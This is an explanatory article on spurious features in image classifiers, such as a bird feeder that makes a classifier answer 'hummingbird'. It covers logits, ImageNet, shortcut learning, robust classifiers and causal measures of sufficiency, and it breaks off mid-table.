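# Harmful and benign spurious features in image classifiers

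## Image classifiers and the cues they learn

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "freight car". Engineers train a neural network on a large number of labelled photographs, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The network ends up responding to whatever in the photographs goes with each label, which includes both the object and its usual surroundings, such as the feeder a hummingbird drinks from or the graffiti on a freight car. Researchers call these surroundings spurious features when a classifier uses them as evidence for the class. A benign spurious feature makes the classifier more confident about a hummingbird that is really there, while a harmful one is enough to produce the answer "hummingbird" for a photograph without one. The feeder and graffiti examples come from *Spurious Features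 Everywhere*, in which Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched a thousand classes for harmful spurious features.

### From pixels to a class name

A neural network processes a photograph in layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, and each layer passes its numbers to the next. The penultimate (second-to-last) layer matters most for what follows. In ResNet50, a common network design, this layer has 2,048 neurons, so it reduces the photograph to a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers are the classifier's internal features. One neuron may respond to stripes, another to wires, and another to a mixture that has no name.

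Getting from this list to a class name takes only simple arithmetic. For each class $k$ the classifier has one weight per neuron and one constant, the bias. It multiplies each internal feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\phi_j(x)$ is the output of neuron $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that neuron for class $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. The result, $f_k(x)$, is the logit, or raw score, of class $k$. The formula adds points from the bird's throat and points from the feeder without distinguishing between them.

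A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

A hypothetical classifier with three classes might give a photograph logits of 6 for "hummingbird", 4 for "bee" and 1 for "freight car". Softmax converts these to about 88%, 12% and 1%. Logits of −4, −6 and −9 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph that scores poorly for every class can therefore still get a confident answer, as long as one class scores a few points higher than the others.

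Such a classifier also has no output for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) explains that most deep networks use softmax, which distributes probability over the known classes only. If the input is a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird on it, and there is no feeder class, some other class will still get the highest probability.

### ImageNet

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that produced ImageNet-1k, the version most researchers use. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers normally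 measure accuracy on the validation images and often call those the test set.

ImageNet's organisers queried search engines for each class name, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Workers saw a class definition and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object. The instructions encouraged them to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects, for variety. A label of "hummingbird" thus records that a hummingbird is somewhere in the image, but not which pixels show it or what else is in the picture. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several ImageNet classes.

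The organisers collected the validation and test images by the same strategy as the training images, which is standard practice. If feeders accompany hummingbirds in the training photographs, they will therefore accompany them in the test photographs too, and using the feeder as evidence will improve a classifier's test score. The sets do not match perfectly. Kisel and colleagues point out that the evaluation images date from up to three years later, that the "canoe" class in the validation set contains only kayaks, and that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires. But these differences are accidents of collection and do not systematically separate objects from their usual surroundings.

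ImageNet-1k is a selection from a much larger set, now usually called ImageNet-21k, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The larger set's main drawback, described in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021), is that its labels overlap, so a picture of a chair may be labelled "chair" or "furniture". Researchers use it mostly for pretraining, a first round of training before they tune a network on ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. It is relevant to spurious features because some cues, such as the bird feeder, are themselves classes in ImageNet-21k.

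### Why training rewards a feeder

To train a classifier, a program runs a labelled photograph through the network, takes the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the correct class, and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with other photographs.

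These shifts are easy to follow in the final layer. On a hummingbird photograph, the weight between a neuron and "hummingbird" rises in proportion to the neuron's output multiplied by $1-p$. On any other photograph, the weight falls in proportion to the neuron's output multiplied by the probability that the classifier wrongly gave to "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird class's training images and part of one in another 15%, while the other classes had no hummingbird feeders. If a neuron responds to bird feeders, its weight therefore rises on the hummingbird photographs that contain one, and no feeder in another class's photographs lowers it. A feeder is thus an excellent predictor of the label when it appears, even though most hummingbird photographs have no feeder.

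This procedure does not check whether a neuron responds to the right thing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) states that a network trained only to minimise error will learn a shortcut for as long as the shortcut helps, even in place of a more informative feature that is harder to learn. The factor $1-p$ makes this worse, because once a cue yields confident correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples flattens out. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that little pressure then remains to learn the object itself.

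*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a very small network can learn a spurious cue at the expense of the real signal. The network's task is "exclusive or" (the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on), and the data also contain a simpler cue that tends to agree with the answer. This cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it, and it is bound to dominate when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible. The feeder is a milder case because about 70% of the hummingbird photographs don't contain one. The classifier has to learn something else to identify those photographs, most likely the bird, so it will probably learn both cues.

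### Core, correlated and spurious features

The class object is the thing that a class label names, here the hummingbird. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. One of its examples of a spurious feature is fingers, for the class "band aid".

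Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated features from spurious ones. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$, such as a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when it often appears together with the object (the overlap $C_k \cap S$ is not empty) but also appears without it (the remainder $S \setminus C_k$ is not empty). A correlated feature becomes spurious when a classifier picks it up as a feature of the class. The word "often" is essential, since the two set conditions alone would make a passing cloud correlated with hummingbirds. The distinction is useful because spuriousness in this sense depends on the trained classifier as well as the photographs, so two classifiers trained on the same photographs can have different spurious features.

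Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that "spurious feature" is hard to define properly, and the field has not agreed on a definition since. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the closely related term "shortcut feature" still has no unified formal definition.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known example of a classifier that relied on the background was deliberately trained to do so. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

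The researchers "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same pictures again with the image regions behind each prediction marked. This time, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow.

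The experiment with wolves and huskies shows that a classifier can rely entirely on the background when the training data permit it, and that trained observers can look at the errors and miss the reason. People often cite it as proof that classifiers in general use backgrounds, but it does not prove that, because its training set made the result almost inevitable. The classifier's task was to tell wolves from huskies, so the experiment did not test how it would classify snow with no animal in it.

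The general name for the phenomenon is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world ones. In the paper's toy demonstration, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned location and not shape. The paper also cites a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because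 some hospitals had more cases.

In these cases the classifier learns the shortcut instead of what it was supposed to learn. Neuhaus and colleagues treat the feeder as a weaker form, in which the classifier has learned to recognise hummingbirds properly but also associates feeders with the hummingbird class. This is harder to detect because the classifier still recognises hummingbirds when there is no feeder nearby.

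### Adversarially robust classifiers

One way to see what a classifier has learned is to keep its weights fixed and change the image. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the score for "hummingbird", makes the change, and repeats. With an ordinary classifier, the score rises sharply while the picture looks the same as before or gains some faint noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to patterns in the data that predict the label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to a human eye. Ordinary training picks up these patterns along with other patterns that help predict the label.

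An adversarially robust classifier is one whose training takes this option away. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L(x, y)$ over images $x$ with labels $y$. Robust training minimises the average of the worst loss that any small change $\delta$ to the image can cause:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, which are typically too small for a person to notice. During training, the program searches for the permitted change that most worsens the current prediction, then updates the weights using the altered image. Patterns that a faint change can erase stop being useful, so the classifier has to rely on larger, visible ones.

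As a result, invisible noise no longer raises a robust classifier's score by much, so a program has to add visible things to the picture to get a high score. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) began with random images that had only the rough statistics of a class, raised the class score step by step, and obtained recognisable pictures of the class. The classifier behind their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so this kind of robustness doesn't show that a classifier is good in general. It is useful because the pictures show the classifier's cues as well as the objects. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras, one type of robust classifier gave poor results because it had relied on the background instead of the animals. Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image, raised one part of the "hummingbird"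 score, and got a picture of a feeder with no bird.

Such a picture is good evidence that the feeder counts towards "hummingbird", but not of how much it counts compared with the scores of the other classes. Suppose that in some photograph the bird adds 6 points to one classifier's "hummingbird" logit and the feeder adds 3, while the best rival class scores 5. Without the bird, "hummingbird" drops to 3 and the rival wins. In a second classifier, where the feeder adds 7 points, "hummingbird" wins even without the bird. Both classifiers give the correct answer when the bird is present, so testing only on hummingbird photographs won't distinguish them. For any cue a classifier has learned, one therefore has to ask whether it only helps the correct class or can decide the prediction by itself.

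## What makes a spurious feature harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when the class object is missing. A bird feeder, for example, is harmful if the classifier answers "hummingbird" for a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird in it. If the feeder only raises the probability of "hummingbird" from 70% to 95% in a photograph of a hummingbird, it is benign, because the answer was already right.

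Let $C_k$ be the set of images that contain the object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of images that contain the cue. A perfect classifier predicts $k$ on $C_k$ and nowhere else. A classifier with a harmful cue also predicts $k$ on images in $S \setminus C_k$, which contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues assume for simplicity that every image either definitely contains the object or definitely doesn't, and that each image belongs to only one class. A photograph of a hummingbird and a bee at the same feeder violates the second assumption, because both answers would be right.

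### Four combinations of object and cue

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) sort images by whether they show the object, the cue, both or neither, because a classifier that relies on the cue makes different mistakes in each group.

| The image shows | Set | Right answer | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and feeder | $C_k \cap S$ | Hummingbird | A miss, if the cue counts against the class |
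| Hummingbird only | $C_k \setminus S$ | Hummingbird | A miss, because the cue is absent |
| Feeder only | $S \setminus C_k$ | Something else | A false "hummingbird" due to the cue |
| Neither | Outside $C_k \cup S$ | Something else | A false "hummingbird" with some other cause |

Harmful features produce the error in the third row. But a classifier can miss a hummingbird for many reasons unrelated to feeders, so a single error isn't enough to identify the cause. Plumb and colleagues therefore compare accuracy between rows. Their recall gap is the accuracy on images with both the object and the cue minus the accuracy on images with only the object. Their hallucination gap is the accuracy on images with neither minus the accuracy on images with only the cue.

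The main example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets. It was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which most rackets appear with people. It answers yes or no for each kind of object rather than choosing a single label. It detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without, a recall gap of 45.4 percentage points. The hallucination gap was only 0.5 points, although every racket it falsely reported was in a photograph with a person. The classifier thus relies heavily on people to find rackets, but a person almost never makes it report a racket that isn't there.

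Neuhaus and colleagues classify a spurious feature as harmful or benign by whether it causes false positives on images that contain the cue but not the object. A cue that is benign in this sense can still do a lot of damage by making the classifier miss objects when the cue is absent. The person is an almost entirely benign cue for rackets, yet the classifier misses more than half of the rackets that appear without a person, so a shop could not rely on it to count rackets on a shelf.

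The first row of the table matters for cues that lower a score. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned that a cat means there is no tie. Such a classifier may overlook a tie because a cat is next to it. Neuhaus and colleagues' definition does not cover this case, because it defines harmful features as those that produce a class prediction.

### Spurious class extension and shared features

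Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways in which a harmful feature affects a classifier. One is spurious class extension, in which the classifier confidently predicts class $k$ on $C_k \cup S$ instead of only on $C_k$. The class in effect includes its usual surroundings, so the classifier treats bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus and other plants as koalas.

A spurious shared feature is a cue that appears in images of two classes, $k$ and $l$. If more of the training images with the cue belong to $k$, the classifier associates the cue with $k$ and predicts $k$ on images of class $l$ that contain it ($C_l \cap S$). In Neuhaus and colleagues' example, water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the classifier mislabels many fountains that have water jets as fireboats. These errors occur on ordinary test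 photographs of fountains and therefore lower test accuracy, whereas a class extension need not lower it at all.

Suppose that 600 fireboat photographs and 200 fountain photographs in a training set contain a water jet, and that a classifier can detect only the jet. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies, 75% fireboat and 25% fountain. Softmax gives those probabilities when the "fireboat" logit exceeds the "fountain" logit by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The jet therefore favours "fireboat" by about 1.1, so the other features of a fountain photograph must favour "fountain" by more than that for it to be classified correctly.

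Training sets no upper limit on the weight of the hummingbird feeder. No other class has feeders in its training photographs, so 100% of the photographs with a feeder are labeled hummingbird. No finite difference between logits produces a probability of exactly 100%, so training keeps pushing the feeder's weight up slightly for as long as it runs. This may be part of the reason a feeder can outweigh an animal that is plainly visible.

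Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs in which a spurious feature overrides an object that is present. Some show bees on a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and four ImageNet classifiers all label them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This is a class extension, because the classifiers apply "hummingbird" to a feeder without a hummingbird. It is also a case of a shared feature, because the feeder has parts that imitate flowers, and flowers accompany both bees and hummingbirds. The shared feature causes the classifiers to label an image of one class as the other. Similarly, they label a grasshopper among leaves "koala". The researchers selected these photographs because all four classifiers got them wrong, so the photographs show that a spurious feature can override a real object but not that it usually does.

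### Necessity and sufficiency

To call a cue "enough" for a prediction is to make a claim about cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for claims of this kind, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain how to estimate. Let $x$ mean that a possible cause is present and $y$ that the outcome occurs, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence. Write $y_x$ for "the outcome would occur if one made the cause present", and $y'_{x'}$ for "the outcome would not occur if one removed the cause". The probability of necessity is

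$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

and the probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

PN is the probability that, in a case where both the cause and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. A court needs something like it to decide whether a chemical made a particular worker ill. PS is the probability that, in a case where neither occurred, introducing the cause would produce the outcome. A health official needs it to judge how dangerous the chemical would be to healthy people who have not been exposed to it.

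Suppose the cause is a feeder in the photograph and the outcome is the classifier's answer "hummingbird". To estimate the probability of necessity (PN), one erases the feeder from feeder photographs that get this answer and counts how many lose it. To estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS), one adds a feeder to photographs that have none and get a different answer, and counts how many switch to "hummingbird". If none of these photographs contains a hummingbird, PS measures how harmful the feeder is.

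Tian and Pearl mostly work with ranges of possible values because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. A classifier is easier to study because one can run it on both a photograph and an edited copy. The hard part is making an edit that changes only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder.

One can also estimate PS from unedited photographs, under two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding: photographs with and without the cue must not differ in other ways that affect the answer. The other is monotonicity, which means that adding the cue never turns a "hummingbird" answer into something else. Tian and Pearl show that PS is then

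$$PS = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')}$$

The numerator is how much the outcome's rate rises when the cause is present. The denominator is the share of cases that could change, since a photograph already classified as "hummingbird" cannot switch to that answer. If monotonicity fails but there is no confounding, the formula gives a lower bound for PS, with negative values replaced by zero.

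PN and PS differ widely in the tennis racket example. Among photographs without a racket, the classifier reported a racket in about 0.5% of those with people and in none of those without, so PS is about 0.5%. Among photographs with a racket, it reported one in 86.6% of those with people and 41.2% of those without. PN is the difference between these rates divided by the rate with people present, $(86.6 - 41.2)/86.6$, or about 52%. A person is therefore necessary for roughly half of the correct detections in photographs with people, but adding a person to a photograph without a racket would almost never produce a false detection.

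These figures depend on assumptions that Plumb and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt. If photographs with and without people differed in no other relevant way, hiding the people should change the classifier's answer in about 45% of photographs that show both a person and a racket, matching the recall gap. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes, the answer changed in 63%. The difference is probably partly because the boxes themselves affect the classifier and partly because rackets without people also differ in size, position or setting.

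Other assumptions can also give single values for PN and PS instead of ranges. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) assume that the outcome with the cause is independent of the outcome without it. They caution that this assumption is inappropriate when an unobserved factor influences both outcomes. The rest of the photograph is such a factor unless the model includes it, because a garden full of red flowers makes "hummingbird" more likely with or without a feeder.

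### Sufficient for the label or for the prediction

Researchers use the same probability of sufficiency (PS) in a definition that seems to contradict the one above. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) defines a feature as non-spurious when it is a sufficient cause of the true label, meaning the label a person would give after looking at the image. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog changes the true label to "dog". Grass is spurious because adding it leaves the label unchanged, however often grass and dogs appear together. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) quantifies the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - PS$.

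In these two papers, a feature is spurious because it is not sufficient for the correct label, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful because it is sufficient for the classifier's prediction. A feeder can meet both conditions, since "hummingbird" is the wrong label for an image of a feeder without a bird, but the classifier may still predict it. A harmful feature therefore has a low PS for the label and a high PS for the prediction, while a benign one has a low PS for both. If a feature has a high PS for the label but a low PS for the prediction, the classifier has failed to learn something it should have. For example, it may overlook a racket unless someone is holding it.

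Joshi and colleagues also separate spurious features by necessity, but they study text. The name of a famous director may correlate with favourable film reviews, but replacing the name leaves the opinion unchanged. The name is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, and they call such features irrelevant. The word "not" doesn't settle whether a review is favourable either, but removing it often reverses the meaning. It has a high probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), and even an ideal classifier has to take it into account.

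The feeder is irrelevant in this sense because a hummingbird is still a hummingbird without it. A classifier could in principle ignore feeders and lose only some confidence on difficult photographs. For "not", Joshi and colleagues point out that the prediction ought to change when the word is removed, so a change doesn't demonstrate a fault. One has to test whether "not" is sufficient for the model's prediction whatever the rest of the text contains. Neuhaus and colleagues use the same criterion for harm, though Joshi and colleagues reached it from a different problem.

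### Measuring sufficiency with counter-examples

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) offers a practical way to test for sufficiency in text classifiers. It starts from cues that are associated with a particular label in the training data. For each cue, it collects counter-examples, which are texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It then compares how often the classifier predicts the associated label on these texts and on texts without the cue. A cue passes this screen if the rate is significantly higher when the cue is present.

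The equivalent for images is to compare photographs of feeders without hummingbirds to photographs with neither, which are the last two rows of the table above. Suppose that a classifier answers "hummingbird" on 40% of the feeder photographs and 5% of the others. Tian and Pearl's formula gives $(0.40 - 0.05)/(1 - 0.05)$, or about 37%. A statistical test alone would be less informative, because the size of the difference matters for harmfulness, and in a large enough sample even a rise from 5% to 6% is statistically significant.

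Ravuru and Srivastava applied their screen to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten cues passed the screen for both models, including heavy word overlap, which is associated with "follows", and a negation in the second sentence, which is associated with "contradicts".

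A classifier may still predict a label more often when a cue is present for some other reason, such as a phrase that tends to accompany the cue. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the texts to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and checked whether the probability of the associated label fell. It fell reliably for nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa, and repeating the training with different random seeds gave the same result. The one cue that failed this test in both models combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. It had the strongest statistical association with its label of the ten, so a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier has learned to use the cue.

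Three further cues affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had the same training texts. Whether a classifier relies on a cue therefore depends on the classifier and can't be determined from the data alone. The rewriting test has a weakness as a test of harmfulness because it measures the average fall in probability, not whether the classifier's answer changes. For the cues that passed, that fall was between about 7 and 15 percentage points, and a benign cue could easily pass too. Showing that a cue is harmful also requires measuring how often the classifier chooses the wrong label on the counter-examples.

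That rate depends on which counter-examples one uses. Joshi and colleagues tested a larger version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs with heavy word overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It gave the right answer for 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI and for 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set with grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives. Word overlap therefore looks almost harmless on MNLI and like a serious fault on HANS, though part of the difference is probably due to the unfamiliar grammar.

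### An example with logits

A small invented classifier shows what decides whether a cue is harmful. Let its "hummingbird" logit be

$$f = -2 + 8\,b + w\,s$$

where $b$ is 1 if the photograph shows a hummingbird and 0 if not, $s$ is 1 if it shows a feeder and 0 if not, and $w$ is the number of points that the classifier gives to a feeder. Assume that the best rival class normally scores 4, and that a bee in the picture raises this to 7.

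| Photograph | Best rival | $f$ at $w=3$ | $f$ at $w=8$ | $f$ at $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and feeder | 4 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Hummingbird only | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Feeder only | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Feeder with a bee | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

All three classifiers recognise a hummingbird with or without a feeder, but they differ on a feeder without a bird. With $w=3$, "hummingbird" scores 1, which is lower than the rival class's score, so the feeder is benign. With $w=8$, it scores 6 and the classifier wrongly predicts "hummingbird". If a bee lands on the feeder, this classifier is right again, because "bee" scores 7. With $w=10$, "hummingbird" scores 8, so the classifier predicts it even with the bee there, as happened in Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs.

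A feeder worth $w$ points produces a false "hummingbird" when $w - 2$ exceeds $r$, the score of the best rival. The rival's score varies from photograph to photograph, so a cue usually causes errors in some photographs and not in others. If $r$ is spread evenly between 2 and 8 over a collection of photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird, a feeder worth 3 points never causes the error, one worth 5 points causes it in 17% of them, one worth 8 points in 67%, and one worth 10 in practically all. Harmfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and simply calling a cue harmful leaves out how often it causes errors.

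Whether a spurious feature is harmful also depends on the other classes available. Adding a class called "bird feeder" that scores 9 on a feeder without a bird would put "hummingbird" behind it on such photographs at all three weights, although the "hummingbird" score has not changed. Conversely, removing "bee" would change some correct answers to an incorrect "hummingbird". Training determines $w$, so a feeder can be harmful in one classifier and benign in another. In practice, classifiers trained on the same photographs often share harmful spurious features, and Neuhaus and colleagues suspect that the cause is the design of the training set more than failures in training.

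A class can win with low confidence. With the feeder alone, the class leads by 2 points at $w=8$, which gives it a softmax probability of at most 88%, and less if several rivals score close to 4. At $w=6.1$ it still wins, but with a probability of at most 52%. The definition of a harmful feature requires only that the class wins, while Neuhaus and colleagues' account of class extension also requires high confidence. A program that discards answers below 80% would reject the error at $w=6.1$ but could accept the one at $w=8$.

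The example also explains the missed rackets. If something in the background raises the best rival's score to 7, a hummingbird without a feeder scores 6 and is misclassified. Adding a feeder that contributes only 3 points would raise the hummingbird score to 9 and correct the prediction. The feeder is necessary for the correct prediction in that photograph, though it could never produce that prediction by itself.

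In real networks, the number of points a feeder adds can depend on the rest of the image. The final layer adds up points, as in the formula for the logit, but its inputs come from earlier layers that process the bird, the feeder and the background together. A feeder might add 8 points in a garden and 3 in a shop window.

### What "alone" means

Neuhaus and colleagues write that a harmful feature "alone" triggers the prediction. "Alone" here means that the class object is missing. Anything else may be present, including objects of other classes. Almost any real photograph of a feeder also shows a garden, a wall or some sky. If "alone" excluded everything except the feature, a photograph of bees on a feeder would not count, and the definition would apply mainly to artificial pictures.

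This reading fits the photographs a classifier is given in use, but it can lead to attributing a prediction to the wrong feature. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched a large photo collection for images that activate the feeder cue, many of the results showed red flowers and no hummingbird, partly because the collection contains few hummingbird feeders. If a classifier labels a photograph of a feeder in a bed of red flowers "hummingbird", the cause may be the feeder, the flowers, or both. Identifying the cause requires more than that one photograph, such as other photographs with only the flowers or a copy with the feeder removed.

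Since the surroundings always contribute something, it helps to state which surroundings one has in mind. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, build this into their definition. They take a model $f$, an outcome $y$, a factor $c$ (such as "the image shows a feeder") and a context, which is a probability distribution over inputs $z$. The factor's sufficiency is the share of inputs with the factor for which the model returns the outcome:

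$$PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1)$$

The user also picks a threshold, for example 90%, above which the factor counts as sufficient. If the context is photographs that lack hummingbirds, sufficiency is the rate of false hummingbirds among feeder photographs. Unlike Pearl's version, it doesn't adjust for photographs that would have been labelled "hummingbird" anyway, so the invented classifier, with rates of 40% with the feeder and 5% without it, has a sufficiency of 40% here and 37% under Pearl's definition. Watson and colleagues' number is easier to obtain, but it would make every cue look perfectly sufficient if a classifier answered "hummingbird" to everything. Checking the rate without the cue guards against this error.

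Some hummingbird feeders have a hummingbird printed on the bottle. A photograph of such a feeder with no real bird present is a cue-only image by the formal definition, but it still shows a hummingbird's throat and wings, which are core features. Neuhaus and colleagues describe cue-only images in their introduction as containing the cue without the "class feature", but their definition requires only that the class object be absent. The introduction's wording is stricter and better for testing a classifier. If the printed bird stays in the photograph, the classifier may predict "hummingbird" because it recognised the printed bird, and a tester would wrongly attribute the prediction to the feeder.

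## When relying on context counts as benign

Neuhaus and colleagues treat a cue as benign when it cannot produce a prediction of the class without the class object. A cue might instead count as benign because it is good evidence for the class. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) propose that a cue is benign if it is harder to learn than the object itself. These standards conflict on some cues, including the bird feeder.

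### Cues that a classifier needs

A classifier may need grass to find cows, just as the tennis racket classifier needed people to find rackets. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, on photographs of cows. Clarifai returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a pasture scene. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and those for another cow by the sea included "mammal" but not "cow". These examples give no evidence that Clarifai reports cows in empty pastures, so grass may well be benign under the sufficiency standard.

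Those photographs only illustrate the problem. Beery and colleagues measured it using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each location hardly changes, so a classifier can easily learn it along with the animals. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on ten of the locations. They then tested it on images from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations in the region. With empty frames excluded, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

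The background probably explains only part of this difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera angle and the bits of background left inside the crop may explain the rest. The mix of species is unlikely to be the main cause, because it was similar overall in both groups of locations.

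These error rates also don't show whether the background was harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense. The classifier had to choose one of 15 animal classes, so whenever it missed a coyote, it reported something else. Perhaps the scrub at a new location resembled a place where the training cameras had mostly photographed bobcats, and that was enough for the classifier to answer "bobcat". Or perhaps the classifier needed a familiar background to recognise a coyote and didn't have one. The scrub is harmful in the first case and benign in the second, but the biologist gets a wrong count in both.

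Researchers are still working on recognising animals in new places. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model for recognising wildlife across regions and tests it on Beery and colleagues' images and on images from the Serengeti.

### Context as evidence

People also use context to recognise objects, which Neuhaus and colleagues give as a reason not to consider every spurious feature harmful. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in a review article, argue that recognition should be more accurate when an object is closely tied to its surroundings. A fire hydrant is always on a pavement, for example, while a plate may be on a table, a shelf or a wall. Torralba had already used context in computer vision in 2001 to predict which objects an image was likely to contain and their likely positions and sizes, so that a program could avoid searching every position at every scale.

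Context is especially useful when the object is hard to see. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2008), in *From Appearance to Context-Based Recognition*, found that people need context to recognise objects accurately in low-resolution images. In later experiments (Parikh, Zitnick and Chen, 2011), people who saw only the context were about as accurate as when they saw only the object's appearance. However, these participants knew that there was an object to name, whereas someone looking at an empty bird feeder can see that there is no bird.

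Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change one's mind. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $H$ mean that a photograph shows a hummingbird and $F$ that it shows a feeder. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(\text{not } H \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

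The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how common feeders are in photographs with and without hummingbirds.

Suppose 1% of the photographs in a collection show a hummingbird, and feeders appear in 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio for a feeder is 30. Suppose also that the ratio is 50 for a blurred, bird-like shape and 1/100 for a clear view with no visible bird, since a hummingbird is only occasionally hidden. If these clues are independent given whether there is a hummingbird, their ratios multiply.

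| What one can see | Odds of a hummingbird | Probability |
|---|---|---|
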